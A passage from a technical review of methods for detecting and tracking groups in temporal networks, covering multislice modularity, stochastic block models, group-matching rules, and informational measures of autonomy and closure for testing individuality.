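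Consider five units, P, Q, R, S and X. In the first snapshot, P, Q and X all have contact with one another, and R has contact with S. In the second, X has left P and Q and has contact with R and S instead. Suppose a method maximises

modularity of the current snapshot − λ × (number of units that changed group),

where the analyst chooses λ. In the second snapshot, modularity is 0.375 if X joins R and S, and 0 if X stays with P and Q. For any λ above 0.375, the method therefore leaves X in its old group.

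If X keeps meeting R and S in every later snapshot, the method makes the same comparison each time, with the same numbers, and never corrects the error. Evidence from several snapshots doesn't accumulate, because each decision uses only the current snapshot and the previous answer. Cazabet and Rossetti warn more generally of "avalanche" effects, in which choices that are each best at the time lead to poor groups in the long run.

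Some methods rely less on past groups. Zhong, Mondragón and Clegg (2026), in *Scalable dynamic community detection on temporal graphs using graph neural networks*, describe versions that use the previous groups only as a starting point for the search, or that reconsider only the groups next to a changed link. These versions save computing time and make the results steadier without adding a fixed penalty for every change.

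The approach suits live monitoring, where future interactions are unknown and the analyst can't keep the whole record in memory. La Fond and colleagues also tried a smoothed version of their method, but it uses the next snapshot as well as the previous one. In the simulated network, the smoothed version found almost exactly the true number of groups. When they planted a similar split and merger in ten weeks of real e-mail data from 986 people, both versions reunited far more of the units that belonged together than a single run did. They acknowledge that smoothing can make the method lag behind a real change.

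### All snapshots at once

Cross-time methods can use everything before and after a moment to decide which groups existed then. The best known is multislice modularity, which Peter Mucha and colleagues introduced in 2010. It gives each unit a copy in every snapshot, here called a slice, and adds an artificial link between successive copies of the same unit. Brabant, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Modularity, a Modularity for Link Streams*, give the formula in a form equivalent to

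Q = (1/2μ) Σ [(A_ijs − k_is k_js / 2m_s) δ_sr + c_isr δ_ij].

The sum covers all pairs of copies in the same group, one of unit i in slice s and the other of unit j in slice r. The symbol δ_sr is 1 if the two slices are the same and 0 otherwise, and δ_ij is defined the same way for units. The first part is therefore ordinary modularity within each slice. The second part adds the coupling c_isr whenever a unit's copies in neighbouring slices share a group. The factor 2μ is the total weight of both kinds of link, counted from both ends.

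Suppose the coupling has the same value c for each of the five units above. Each slice contributes 3 to the sum if its groups match its contacts, but the second slice contributes 0 if X stays grouped with P and Q. A unit that keeps its group adds 2c, because the sum counts the link between its copies in both directions.

| Description | Sum within slices | Coupling | Multislice modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
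| X changes group | 6 | 8c | (6 + 8c)/(16 + 10c) |
| X stays in its old group | 3 | 10c | (3 + 10c)/(16 + 10c) |

The two scores are equal at c = 1.5. Above that value, the result no longer shows X's real change of membership. The method also can't determine which group X belonged to, because placing X with R and S in both slices scores the same as placing it with P and Q in both.

Unlike the slice-by-slice penalty, the coupling allows evidence to accumulate across slices. If X spends several slices in each group, the threshold becomes 1.5 times the number of slices in the shorter stay. With a coupling of 2, the method misses the move when X spends one slice in each group but finds it when X spends two. If X visits R and S and then returns to P and Q, it changes groups twice, so the threshold is only 0.75 for each slice of the visit. The coupling thus sets a minimum length for the visits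 that the method can find.

That minimum can depend on the window length. Suppose all contacts are continuous and the links record only whether there was contact. Halving the window length gives X two slices in each group instead of one, which doubles the minimum from 1.5 to 3 although the events are the same. Weighting each link by its contacts removes this effect in this example. But Brabant and colleagues show that scores still aren't comparable between window lengths, because every extra slice adds links between copies and because the number of contacts expected by chance depends on who else was active in the same slice. If idle units keep a copy in every slice, the coupling also raises the score for keeping them in a group in which they have no contact.

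Mitra and colleagues object to the artificial links because they consider it arbitrary to treat a unit's connection with its own later copy as comparable to a connection between two units. They avoid these links by using data in which each real link already joins two different times, such as a citation from one year to an earlier one. They then run the Louvain algorithm on a network whose members are units at particular times.

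In blog data from 2010, this produced 16 groups with the same core of three blogs, spaced about a week apart. They reflected a film blog's weekly selection of posts. An analyst still has to decide whether these are 16 groups or one that keeps returning. The method also tended to find too many groups when the structure was weak. In simulated citations among four planted groups, it found 5 groups when all citations stayed inside a group, 9 when 85% did, and 16 when half did.

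Cazabet and Rossetti consider cross-time methods the best choice when long-term coherence matters most. These methods are less suitable for live monitoring because new data can change the groups already reported for earlier periods.

### Dynamic stochastic block models

A stochastic block model is a recipe for generating networks. It gives each unit a group label, and the chance of a link between two units depends only on their labels. To find groups, an analyst works backwards from the observed links with Bayes' rule:

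P(labels | links) ∝ P(links | labels) × P(labels).

The last factor, the prior, is the probability assigned to each set of labels before looking at the links. A dynamic version has labels for every slice, and its prior describes how units move between groups. In many models, the labels follow a Markov process, in which each unit keeps or changes its label with probabilities that depend only on its label in the previous slice.

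*Community-Size Biases in Statistical Inference of Communities in Temporal Networks* (Faust, Amini and Porter, January 2026) showed that common priors are biased against very large and very small groups. The simplest prior makes every set of labels equally likely. With 50 units and two groups, this is the same as tossing a fair coin for each unit, so nearly all sets of labels give groups of similar size. The chance that a particular group has five members or fewer is about two in a billion. If all sizes from 0 to 50 were equally likely, the chance would be about 12%.

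Markov models can begin with a more even spread of group sizes, but the spread narrows over time. Suppose all 50 units start in one group and each has a 20% chance of switching between the two groups at every step. The expected size of the first group then falls from 50 to 40, 34 and 30.4, and continues towards 25. Because units move independently, unequal group sizes tend to become more equal, even without evidence for this in the data.

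Faust and colleagues measured this concentration by adding the squared probabilities of all possible group sizes. For 50 units, the lowest possible sum is 1.96%, which occurs when every size is equally likely. With two groups, the sum was about 8% in every slice under the coin-tossing prior. Under two Markov models, one based on Yang and colleagues and the other on Bazzi and colleagues, it started at 1.96% and reached 2.26% and 2.50% by the fifth slice. With five groups, the Markov models' sums rose from about 4.4% to 5.97% and 4.85%.

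Their alternative first draws how many members of each group stay, which can be any number from none to all. It then divides the rest among the other groups, with every division equally likely, and only then picks at random which members move. The concentration stayed at 1.96% through all five slices with two groups, and rose only from 4.35% to 4.43% with five.

The researchers tested the priors on simulated networks of 100 units, with two groups and five slices. Any two units had a 25% chance of being linked if they were in the same group and a 10% chance if they were not. The new prior recovered the groups better than the Bazzi model when the larger group had about 70, 80 or 90 members, but worse when the groups were similar in size, with a baseline split of 50–50 or 60–40. It beat the Yang model at every size, though at 80 the difference was not statistically significant. These tests don't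 measure how the new prior performs on real data.

The bias matters for counting because transient groups are often small compared with the whole system. It should be worst with short windows, where each snapshot has few links and the prior has more influence. Faust and Porter had earlier found that Markov priors led to too few cohesive groups in a related problem, detecting dense cores with sparse surroundings. In the 2026 tests, every model was given the number of groups, so the tests don't show whether the methods would find the right number themselves.

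Some block models also use the exact times of interactions, but Brabant, Bonifati and Cazabet note that most of these keep each unit in one group throughout and let only the rates of contact change. Such a model can show two groups interacting more often over time, but it can't show a unit moving from one group to the other.

### Time-stamped links without snapshots

Brabant and colleagues adapted modularity to exact times in their 2024 paper. Their longitudinal modularity counts a contact as internal if both units belong to the same group at that moment:

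Q = (1/2m) Σ [L_uv − (k_u k_v / 2m) √(T_u T_v) / T] − (θ/2m) Σ n_u.

The first sum covers all groups and, within each, all pairs of units u and v. L_uv is the number of contacts the pair has while both are in the group, T_u and T_v are the times that each spends in it, and T is the length of the record. A short membership therefore needs fewer contacts to exceed chance. The second sum is the penalty for changing group, where n_u is the number of changes by each unit and θ is the price of one change. (A stricter version replaces √(T_u T_v) with the lifetime of the whole group, which favours groups whose members all stay to the end.)

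For the four busy pairs of the example log, every unit stays in one group for all 12 minutes, so the score is again 0.623. If C, D, E and F instead form a separate group during minute 7, when D and E exchange their one message, and then return to their pairs, that message becomes internal, but the description contains eight changes of group. This description scores higher than the four constant pairs only if θ is below about 0.10.

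A set of groups has the same longitudinal modularity whether the record lists exact times or pools them into windows without losing any contacts. Analysts can therefore compare groups found with different windows, as Brabant and colleagues did for five days of contacts in a French high school. Multislice modularity scored better than separate snapshots with matching, but the score penalises changes of group, which gives an advantage to methods that favour continuity. The best window for the multislice method was 5 minutes under one version of the score and 30 minutes under the other. The best-scoring division had 48 groups with the penalty and 23,564 without it.

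The 2025 algorithm LAGO searches for the groups with the highest longitudinal modularity. It considers only the moments when a unit has a contact, because adding idle time at either end of a membership can never raise the score. LAGO starts with each unit at each active moment as its own group. It then tries merging each group with a group it has contact with, or with the same unit's group just before or after, and makes the merger that raises the score most. It repeats this with larger and larger groups. A later step corrects early mistakes by moving single moments or a pair of units in contact. Moving the pair can raise the score even when moving just one of the units would lower it.

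In simulations with no contact between groups, Brabant and colleagues found that LAGO recovered the planted groups well, though it often reached a poorer solution in larger networks when using the stricter version of the score. They also applied it to one day of data from a primary school, covering 72 pupils from three classes over 1,555 time steps. For the pupil they examined, LAGO found 11 groups. The first three and last three contained mostly classmates, and the early ones lasted about an hour, like the school's lessons. Five smaller changes of company happened during the lunch break. Multislice modularity gave less meaningful groups. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because it relies on inspecting one pupil's timeline, with no record of the true groups and with settings chosen to give a manageable number of them.

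The 2026 extension by Brabant, Bonifati and Cazabet accounts for the direction, weight and duration of contacts, and for delays between sending and arrival. They tested it on Eurovision votes, bicycle trips and posts on the social network Bluesky, and found that these modelling choices changed the resulting groups.

LAGO becomes slow on large records, and Zhong and colleagues designed a neural network to handle them. It gives each unit a position in an abstract space at every moment when the unit has a contact. Training proceeds in these steps:

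1. Pick a moment and pool all contacts within a distance Δ on either side of it. A contact at distance d from that moment has weight e^(−d/τ), so nearby contacts count more.
2. Follow random walks of a few steps through this local network to measure how strongly each pair of units is connected, directly or through others.
3. Subtract the connection expected by chance, as in modularity.
4. Adjust the neural network so that strongly connected units move closer together in the space and the others move apart.

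After many repetitions, a standard clustering algorithm divides all the positions into K groups. A unit can change groups over time.

On simulated networks with known groups, the method was usually at least as accurate as the best alternative. It was consistently more accurate than LAGO, which didn't finish the larger networks within an hour. Multislice modularity did well with few slices but got worse with more, even though Zhong and colleagues had given it the true slice boundaries, which nobody would know for real data. However, the simulated groups changed only at slice boundaries, so the test didn't include the gradual changes that exact times should help to reveal.

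Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to computer science papers published from 2016 to 2025, with about 2.3 million authors and 13.1 million co-authorship links. Five runs agreed fairly well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Two large groups merged early in the period, and the merged group split around 2020 into two groups with a similar mix of subfields. The researchers chose the number of groups, K, themselves. They tried a range of values and picked 15,000, which gave the highest longitudinal modularity and was near the point where adding groups stopped making the clusters much tighter.

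### The time settings that remain

Each method leaves the analyst with different choices about time.

| Method | Time settings |
|---|---|
| Separate snapshots | window length, stride and starting point |
| Penalty on change from the previous snapshot | the same, plus the penalty λ |
| Multislice modularity | the same, plus the coupling c |
| Dynamic block model | slice length, plus the prior on changes of group |
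| LAGO | the price θ of a change of group |
| Neural network of Zhong and colleagues | the distance Δ and the decay time τ |

Δ is a time window, although Zhong and colleagues present their method as free of assumptions about time windows. It is centred on a different moment at each training step, but it can still be too short or too long. The method rescales every record to run from 0 to 1, so the same Δ and τ cover twice as many minutes in a record twice as long. An analyst who adds new data has to adjust both values so that they cover the same amount of time as before. The researchers also used yearly windows to identify the merger and the split, by comparing the groups of consecutive years.

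Some methods without snapshots update the groups after every change in the network, which works only if links last. Rossetti and Cazabet describe how analysts give brief contacts an artificial lifetime, either by keeping each link for a fixed period after contact or by giving it a weight that decays. A longer lifetime has much the same effect as a longer window, because contacts that never coincided can appear in the network together.

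An analyst can compare such different settings by working out the shortest visit detectable with each. In the five-unit example, with a coupling of 2, the shortest detectable visit by X lasts three slices. For the primary school, Brabant and colleagues set LAGO's θ to 15. A visit to another group involves two changes, which carry a total penalty of 30. The score counts every contact twice, so the visit has to bring at least about 15 extra contacts inside a group to be detected. At one contact every 20 seconds, this takes five minutes with a single partner, or half that with two partners at once.

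## Deciding whether a later group is the same group

Grouping each snapshot separately gives one list of groups per window. To say that a group lasted, grew or dissolved, an analyst also needs a rule for deciding which later group, if any, is the same as an earlier one. The total number of groups in the record depends on that rule.

### Matching by shared members

The simplest rule uses the Jaccard overlap of two groups, which is the same ratio as for the links of two snapshots, applied to members instead:

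J(G₁, G₂) = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|.

The analyst treats the later group as a continuation of the earlier one if their overlap exceeds a threshold θ. Greene, Doyle and Cunningham (2011), in *Tracking the Evolution of Communities in Dynamic Social Networks*, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 on simulated networks of 15,000 units. When 30% or more of the units changed group at each step, a threshold of 0.5 gave worse results than pooling all the steps into one network, but a threshold of 0.1 still recovered the groups built into the simulation almost perfectly.

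Low thresholds were safe in that test because groups of 20 to 60 members rarely share anyone by chance in such a large network. Groups in a small system often do. If 100 units in two groups of 50 reshuffle at random into two new groups of 50, each new group shares about 25 members with each old one. The overlap is then 25/75, or one third, without any real continuity. Pereira, Lopes and Louçã (2021), in *Community identity in a temporal network*, therefore adjust the Jaccard overlap so that it is 0 when two groups share no more members than chance would produce.

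Jaccard overlap treats all members alike and gives one score for both directions. Bródka, Saganowski and Kazienko (2012), in *GED*, use two scores instead. GED stands for Group Evolution Discovery, and its inclusion score measures how much of one group is found in another:

I(G₁, G₂) = (share of G₁'s members who are also in G₂) × (those members' share of the total importance in G₁).

They measure importance by social position, which is high for units that other important units contact often, but other measures would also work. Suppose one member of a group of ten has half of the group's total importance. If that member leaves, the inclusion of the old group in the new one is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the other nine are equally important and one of them leaves instead, the inclusion is 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85.

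GED compares every group in one window with every group in the next. The threshold α applies to the inclusion of the earlier group in the later one, and β to the reverse. Bródka and colleagues suggest values from 50% to 100%. The rules below follow *Influence of the Dynamic Social Network Timeframe Type and Size* (Saganowski, Bródka and Kazienko, 2012).

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Continuing | both inclusions reach their thresholds and the groups are equal in size |
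| Growing | both reach them and the later group is larger; or only one does, the later group is at least as large, and it matches no other earlier group |
| Shrinking | both reach them and the earlier group is larger; or only one does, the earlier group is at least as large, and it matches no other later group |
| Merging | only one reaches its threshold, the later group is at least as large, and it matches several earlier groups |
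| Splitting | only one reaches its threshold, the earlier group is at least as large, and it matches several later groups |
| Dissolving | an earlier group has inclusions below 10%, in both directions, with every later group |
| Forming | a later group has inclusions below 10%, in both directions, with every earlier group |

In the four-minute windows of the example log, connected components give two groups (A to D and E to H), then one group of eight, then the original two again. Each smaller group lies entirely inside the group of eight, so its inclusion in that group is 1. The inclusion of the group of eight in each smaller group is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if contacts measure importance, because each smaller group has half of the members and takes part in half of the contacts. With any of the suggested thresholds, GED therefore classifies the changes as a merger followed by a split.

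The Jaccard overlap is 4/8, or 0.5, in every case. With a threshold of 0.5, the groups match only if an overlap equal to the threshold counts as a match.

### Five groups, three or two

GED's labels describe what happened between windows, but not which groups kept their identity. Cazabet and Rossetti distinguish two ways to record a history. An event graph has a point for each group in each window and an arrow wherever one group continues into another. Persistent labels give a group the same name in every window where it exists. The event graph of the example log has five points and four arrows under any rule that recognises the merger and the split, but the number of persistent labels depends on how the analyst interprets those events.

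| Rule | Groups in the whole record | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Every merger or split ends the groups involved | A–D, E–H, A–H, a second A–D, a second E–H | 5 |
| Groups with the same members are the same group, even after a gap | A–D, E–H, A–H | 3 |
| A merger that lasts one window is noise | A–D, E–H | 2 |

An analyst who goes on to test these groups for individuality therefore starts with five, three or two candidates.

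Even a single method can give different counts depending on its settings. Greene and colleagues match a new group to an earlier one if its overlap with the earlier group's last observed form exceeds a threshold, and they declare a group dead after a chosen number of consecutive windows without a match. With a threshold of 0.5, A–D and E–H have no match in the middle window and then return, so the count is three, or five if one missed window is enough for death. With a threshold of 0.4, both groups continue into the merged group and then both split, which gives four histories, one for each combination of an earlier and a later group.

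Morini, Flandrin and colleagues (2017), in *Revealing evolutions in dynamical networks*, describe a correction that produces the count of two. For each group, they find the most similar groups one and two windows before and after it. If two groups merge in one window and each has a clear successor in the next, they treat the merger as noise and divide the merged group again. Each unit goes back to the group it belonged to before or after, or to one of the two at random if it belonged to both. They reunite groups after a one-window split in the same way.

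Morini and colleagues applied the method to 6,500 scientific papers related to wavelets, a mathematical technique used in image compression. It divided 12 groups and merged 12, which affected about 10% of the papers. In one case, a mathematical and an engineering line of research that had been separate for 20 years appeared as one group in 1994. The corrections barely lowered modularity, so the corrected groups fit each snapshot almost as well as the original ones. They justify the correction by arguing that a scientific field doesn't appear and disappear within a year. Someone studying other units needs a similar reason to believe that real mergers last longer than one window. In the example log, the merger depends on one of the 19 messages in its window, so it could plausibly be noise, but one message could also pass on a task that changes what the other group does.

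The correction also depends on the stride. If windows overlap, the same merger appears in several consecutive windows, so a rule that removes only one-window mergers does not remove it, and the count is no longer two.

### Gradual turnover

Groups can also change completely without merging or splitting. Suppose a group of ten replaces one of its original members at each step and never takes back anyone who has left. After k steps, it shares 10 − k members with the original group, and the two groups have 10 + k distinct members in total, so their Jaccard overlap is (10 − k)/(10 + k). If all members are equally important, the GED inclusion is the square of the share of original members who remain.

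| Steps between comparisons | Members shared | Jaccard overlap | GED inclusion, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 7 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 6 | 6/14 = 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 3 | 3/17 = 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a Jaccard threshold of 0.5, an analyst who compares the group at every step concludes that it continues, while one who compares it at every fourth step concludes from the same changes that it ended and another group took its place. At this threshold, a group of constant size can lose at most a third of its members between comparisons and still count as the same group.

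GED with thresholds of 50% reports a continuing group if the comparisons are one or two steps apart. If they are seven or more steps apart, it reports that one group dissolved and another formed. At three to six steps, it assigns no event because the inclusions are too low for a match and too high for a dissolution.

In *Quantifying social group evolution* (2007), Palla, Barabási and Vicsek studied joint papers by over 30,000 physicists and phone calls among more than 4 million people. Small groups lasted longest when their membership hardly changed. One group of co-authors had a core of three people who stayed together for 52 months. Large groups, however, lasted longest when they kept replacing members, until practically everyone was new. Palla and colleagues compare these large groups to a school or a company.

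Their matching method makes such histories possible. It pools the links of two consecutive snapshots, finds groups in the combined network, and matches the old and new groups that lie inside the same combined group, starting with the largest overlap and requiring no minimum. A fixed Jaccard threshold could have hidden the result, because it would count groups with fast turnover as ending too early, and the large groups had the fastest turnover.

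### The ship of Theseus

After ten steps, the group in the example has none of its original members. Cazabet and Rossetti compare this to the ship of Theseus, a puzzle told by Plutarch. The keepers of ship A replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left, which gives ship B. Someone who kept the old planks then builds ship C from them. Either B or C could be considered the same ship as A.

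In the turnover example, B is the group after ten steps, and C is the group that forms if the ten original members start to interact with one another again. The original group, A, has an overlap of 0 with B and 1 with C. But at each of the ten steps from A to B, the group has an overlap of 9/11 with the group one step earlier.

Cazabet and Rossetti point out that every tracking algorithm has to identify either B or C with A, although researchers have rarely discussed this choice. Methods that match consecutive windows, such as that of Greene and colleagues, identify B with A. A method by Falkowski and colleagues also compares groups in distant windows, and is more likely to identify C with A. Multislice modularity lets the analyst set how much closeness in time counts, so it can give either result. Most methods match consecutive windows for simplicity and ignore the similarity between A and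 C, although groups that disband and later re-form are probably common.

Matching consecutive windows doesn't always preserve B's identity in practice. In *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs*, Cazabet, Boudebza and Rossetti (2020) tested six algorithms on a simulated network containing a ship of Theseus with eight members. One algorithm grouped each snapshot separately, then matched two groups if each was the other's best match and their overlap was above 0.3. When the boundaries between groups were blurred, this algorithm kept giving the ship new labels. A single badly grouped snapshot can break the chain of matches, a failure the researchers call identity loss. Falkowski's method and two that smooth the groups during detection partly avoided this problem, but one of the smoothing methods also merged two separate groups.

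Liechti and Bonhoeffer (2019), in *A time resolved clustering method revealing longterm structures*, make the chain less fragile by matching two groups if each contains the largest share of the other's members, counting only units present in both snapshots. If the members who leave the example group also leave the record, the remaining members all stay together, so the group matches even when only every fourth step is compared. The method can also look back over several snapshots, so a group that splits briefly and reunites keeps its identity. The analyst sets how far back it can look, which in effect decides how long a separation can last before it counts as a real split.

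Pereira and colleagues describe a group's identity as relative, like that of a football club that remains the same club after all its players have changed. They argue that the record of interactions alone can't settle when such an identity ends. For example, a shareholder meeting needs a quorum, whose size comes from the company's rules. Instead of relying on membership, an analyst could also intervene on the earlier group and see which later group responds.

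### How windows change the number of events

Saganowski and colleagues tested how much GED's results depend on the time windows. They used 17 months of messages, forum posts and photo exchanges among 3,690 users of a Polish website for people building their own houses. They set both thresholds to 70%.

| Window and stride in days | Forming or dissolving | Growing or shrinking | Continuing | Merging or splitting | Total |
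|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 406 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 408 |
| 90, 90 | 350 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 351 |
| 90, 60 | 357 | 65 | 11 | 4 | 437 |
| 90, 30 | 400 | 295 | 129 | 52 | 876 |
| 180, 30 | 333 | 598 | 549 | 132 | 1,612 |
| Growing from 30 to 480, 30 | 227 | 582 | 1,030 | 125 | 1,964 |

With side-by-side windows, almost every group seemed to form and then dissolve with no history in between. The windows in the last row all start on the first day, so each one contains everything in the previous one, and no group can dissolve.

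The researchers conclude that overlapping windows are best for networks that change quickly, because they reveal more of how groups develop. But consecutive 180-day windows that start 30 days apart share five sixths of their days, so a group can seem to continue because the same messages appear in both. The 549 continuing events are therefore weak evidence of lasting groups. A fairer test would compare windows that share no days. The side-by-side windows meet this condition, and they contained no continuing groups.

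The thresholds also affect how many events are found. Bródka and colleagues analyzed university e-mails among 5,845 addresses, divided into 14 overlapping windows. When they raised both thresholds from 50% to 100%, the number of events fell from 1,734 to 1,091, and mergers fell from 398 to 173. Only the numbers of forming and dissolving events stayed the same, because their 10% limit is fixed.

The type of record also matters. In *Predicting Community Evolution in Social Networks* (2015), most groups in data from Facebook and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, lasted only one window. On the blogging site Salon24, groups lasted longer and mostly merged and split. Such records are hard to compare without knowing whether each window length suits the pace of its network.

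### Graded events

A fixed threshold turns a small difference in overlap into a different event. Failla, Cazabet and colleagues (2024), in *Describing group evolution in temporal data using multi-faceted events*, replace single labels with weights. Looking back from a group to the previous window, they measure three quantities between 0 and 1:

- Unicity (U) is high if one earlier group supplied far more of the members than any other.
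- Identity (I) is high if the earlier groups passed on most of their members.
- Outflow (O) is the share of members who are new to the record.

A merger has weight (1 − U) × I × (1 − O), and a continuation has weight U × I × (1 − O). Six similar products cover other events, such as birth and growth, and the eight weights sum to 1. The same quantities also apply forwards in time, where outflow measures the members who leave the record.

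Traced back from the later window, the group of eight in the example log is a pure merger. It has two equal sources (U = 0), which passed on all their members (I = 1), and nobody is new (O = 0). Traced forwards from A–D, the event is half a continuation and half an "ancestor" event, in which a group becomes a small part of a larger one. In the turnover example, if members who leave the group also leave the record, continuation has a weight of 0.81 when the group is compared at every step and 0.36 when it is compared at every fourth step, which is still the largest of the eight weights.

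Failla and colleagues also examined face-to-face contacts in a hospital, using one time window per day. Greene and colleagues' rules classified one group as the growth of an earlier one. For the same group, the graded weights were 0.34 for a reorganisation of several groups, 0.25 for a merger, 0.19 for an offshoot of a larger group and only 0.14 for a continuation. The weights describe the group's mixed origins better than the single label does, although there was no independent account of what had happened to check either description against.

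The average continuation weight measures how stable the groups are at each window length. In a primary school it was 0.36 with one-minute windows and 0.78 with daily windows, where the groups matched the school classes. In the hospital it fell from 0.55 to 0.14. Failla and colleagues conclude that no method can identify events reliably when the groups are that unstable.

The software library CDlib offers the graded events as well as the older rules. The weights don't directly give a number of groups, so the analyst still has to decide how much continuation is enough to count two groups as the same.

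### When silence ends a group

If a group is missing from a window, its members may have stopped interacting, or they may still be active in other groups. When a group dies, Pereira and colleagues call the first case vanishing and the second absorption. But a group whose members have stopped interacting may be only temporarily inactive.

Bródka and colleagues treat a silent group as dissolved and count it as new if it returns. In their e-mail data, 186 groups dissolved and 122 formed, mainly because the last window fell in the summer holidays. Many of the dissolved groups may have resumed in the autumn, after the record ended.

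Greene and colleagues treat a group as ended after d consecutive windows without a match, and used d = 3 in their tests. With one-minute windows in the example log, A to D form a single component only at minutes 2, 6 and 10, so the group is missing for three windows at a time. If a match requires an overlap above 0.5, d = 3 gives three separate A–D groups, while d = 4 gives one group that appears three times. With two-minute windows, each gap lasts only one window, so d = 2 is enough to give one group. An analyst who changes the window length should therefore fix the permitted gap in minutes and recalculate d.

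In the simulations by Cazabet and colleagues, Falkowski's method recognised a group that repeatedly disappeared and returned, while matching consecutive snapshots did not. But Falkowski's method compares every snapshot with all the others, so its running time rises quickly as the record gets longer.

The usual waiting times between contacts can help set the permitted gap. If a group's waits are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, only 1% last longer than 46 minutes, so a longer silence is fairly good evidence that something has changed. With the bursty waits from the earlier example, which have the same mean, about 6% last longer than 46 minutes, and 1% last longer than about three and a half hours.

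## Testing a group for individuality with a sliding window

Matching gives each candidate group a list of members for every window. To test whether a candidate is an individual, the analyst also needs a record of its members' states. In each window, the analyst pairs every state of the group with its state one lag later, counts how often each pair occurs, and calculates information measures from the counts. The analyst then moves the window forward by one stride and repeats the calculation, so a group can pass the test in some windows and fail it in others.

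### Autonomy and closure

Krakauer and colleagues divide the whole record into a system and its environment. Let S be the system's present state, E the environment's present state, and S′ the system's state one lag later. They define four measures:

- Autonomy: A* = I(S′; S)
- Autonomy given the environment: A = I(S′; S | E)
- Non-closure: nC = I(S′; E | S)
- Non-trivial informational closure: NTIC = A* − A = I(S′; E) − nC

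A* is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state. A is how much the system's present state adds to that prediction for an observer who already knows the environment. Non-closure is how much the environment adds for an observer who already knows the system's present state. If non-closure is zero, the system is informationally closed. NTIC is high if the environment could be used to predict the system's next state but the system's present state already contains the same information.

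Four arrangements of fair coins show how the measures differ.

| Rule for the next state | A* | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps its value; E is unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S copies E, which is a fresh coin each time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S records whether S and E differed; E is a fresh coin each time | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| S and E always hold the same value and keep it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

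In every row, A* + nC equals A + I(S′; E), because both sums measure the information that the system and environment together provide about S′. The sums differ only in whether they assign the information these two share to the system or to the environment.

The last row shows that a closed system need not be isolated. The environment might even hold the system at its value, as long as the system's own state already predicts that influence. The third row is a case of synergy, which lowers NTIC. In their 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues had expected NTIC to be high for communities whose members interact synergistically with their surroundings. The 2020 version instead associates colonies with a high A and organisms with a high A*.

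Closure also means that the system's earlier states add nothing to the prediction once its present state is known. The reverse doesn't hold, since in the second row earlier states of S don't help predict S′, but the environment determines S′ completely.

### Enlarging a candidate one unit at a time

The members that a detection method puts together may not be the right ones for this test. Krakauer and colleagues therefore suggest moving variables from the environment into the system one at a time and recalculating. If ΔS is the new variable and R is the rest of the environment, the measures become

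A*(new) = A* + I(ΔS′; S | S′) + I(S′, ΔS′; ΔS | S)

nC(new) = nC − I(S′; ΔS | S) + I(ΔS′; R | S, ΔS, S′).

If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual. But the two terms added to A* are mutual informations, which are never negative, so autonomy can't fall as the system grows. The same is true of A. The whole record therefore has at least as much autonomy as any group in it, and it is automatically closed because it has no environment left.

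The 2014 version's rule of stopping when autonomy no longer rises can still join unrelated units. Suppose two units each keep a random bit and neither affects the other. Each has 1 bit of autonomy and the pair has 2, so the rule joins them. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 version that their measures can't locate exact boundaries without a penalty on size, and they leave the choice of penalty open.

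One way to penalise larger groups is to divide autonomy by the number of members. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) does this for groups of simulated species. The two unrelated units then score 1 bit per member whether or not they are joined, so the rule no longer favours joining them, but it doesn't reject the pair either. A stricter rule accepts a group only if it has some autonomy, is closed, and contains no smaller group that meets both conditions. This counts the unrelated units as two individuals, but it also excludes nested individuals, which Krakauer and colleagues want to allow.

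Adding one unit at a time can also miss an individual. Suppose B and C are fresh coin flips at each step, and A records whether they differed at the previous step. Starting from A, adding B or C alone leaves autonomy at 0 and non-closure at 1 bit, so the search stops. Adding both would raise autonomy to 1 bit and close the system. A search of every possible group would find this group, but *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 254 for eight units and over a million for twenty.

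### Two units that swap their bits

The lag can change the number of individuals even if the analyst knows the system perfectly. Suppose X and Y each hold one bit and swap bits at every step. The analyst observes many runs, each starting from two independent fair bits.

| Lag | Candidate | Autonomy | Non-closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | X or Y alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 step | X and Y together | 2 bits | 0 bits |
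| 2 steps | X or Y alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 steps | X and Y together | 2 bits | 0 bits |

After one step, X holds the bit that Y had, so X's own earlier state doesn't help predict it. Only the pair is closed, so the strict rule gives one individual, as it does at every odd lag. After two steps, each bit is back where it started. Each unit's earlier state then predicts its current state perfectly and the other unit's adds nothing, so the rule gives two individuals, as it does at every even lag.

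The units act once per step, which is a reason to use a lag of one step, but an analyst with a real log may not know how often they act. If the instrument records the state only at every second step, the log misses the swap and the count is two at every lag the analyst can test.

Krakauer and colleagues warn about very short and very long intervals, but they expect evidence for the right time scale and the right variables to build together as the search identifies individuals. Here the search gives no reason to prefer either lag, because the pair has 2 bits at both and the smallest closed systems are equally well defined at both. The analyst can only report a count for each lag or choose one for a reason outside the search, such as how long the units take to respond.

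The result also depends on using many runs. If a single run starts with two equal bits, neither unit ever changes, so every entropy is 0 and there are no individuals. If it starts with different bits, X alternates between 0 and 1, so its own past predicts it perfectly even at lag 1, as does Y's past. With a window that slides along this run, each unit has 1 bit of autonomy and is closed, which gives two individuals at the lag where many runs gave one. The run never contains the cases that would reveal the swap, but an analyst who can intervene could create them by setting one bit and observing which unit changes.

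### Short windows favour large groups

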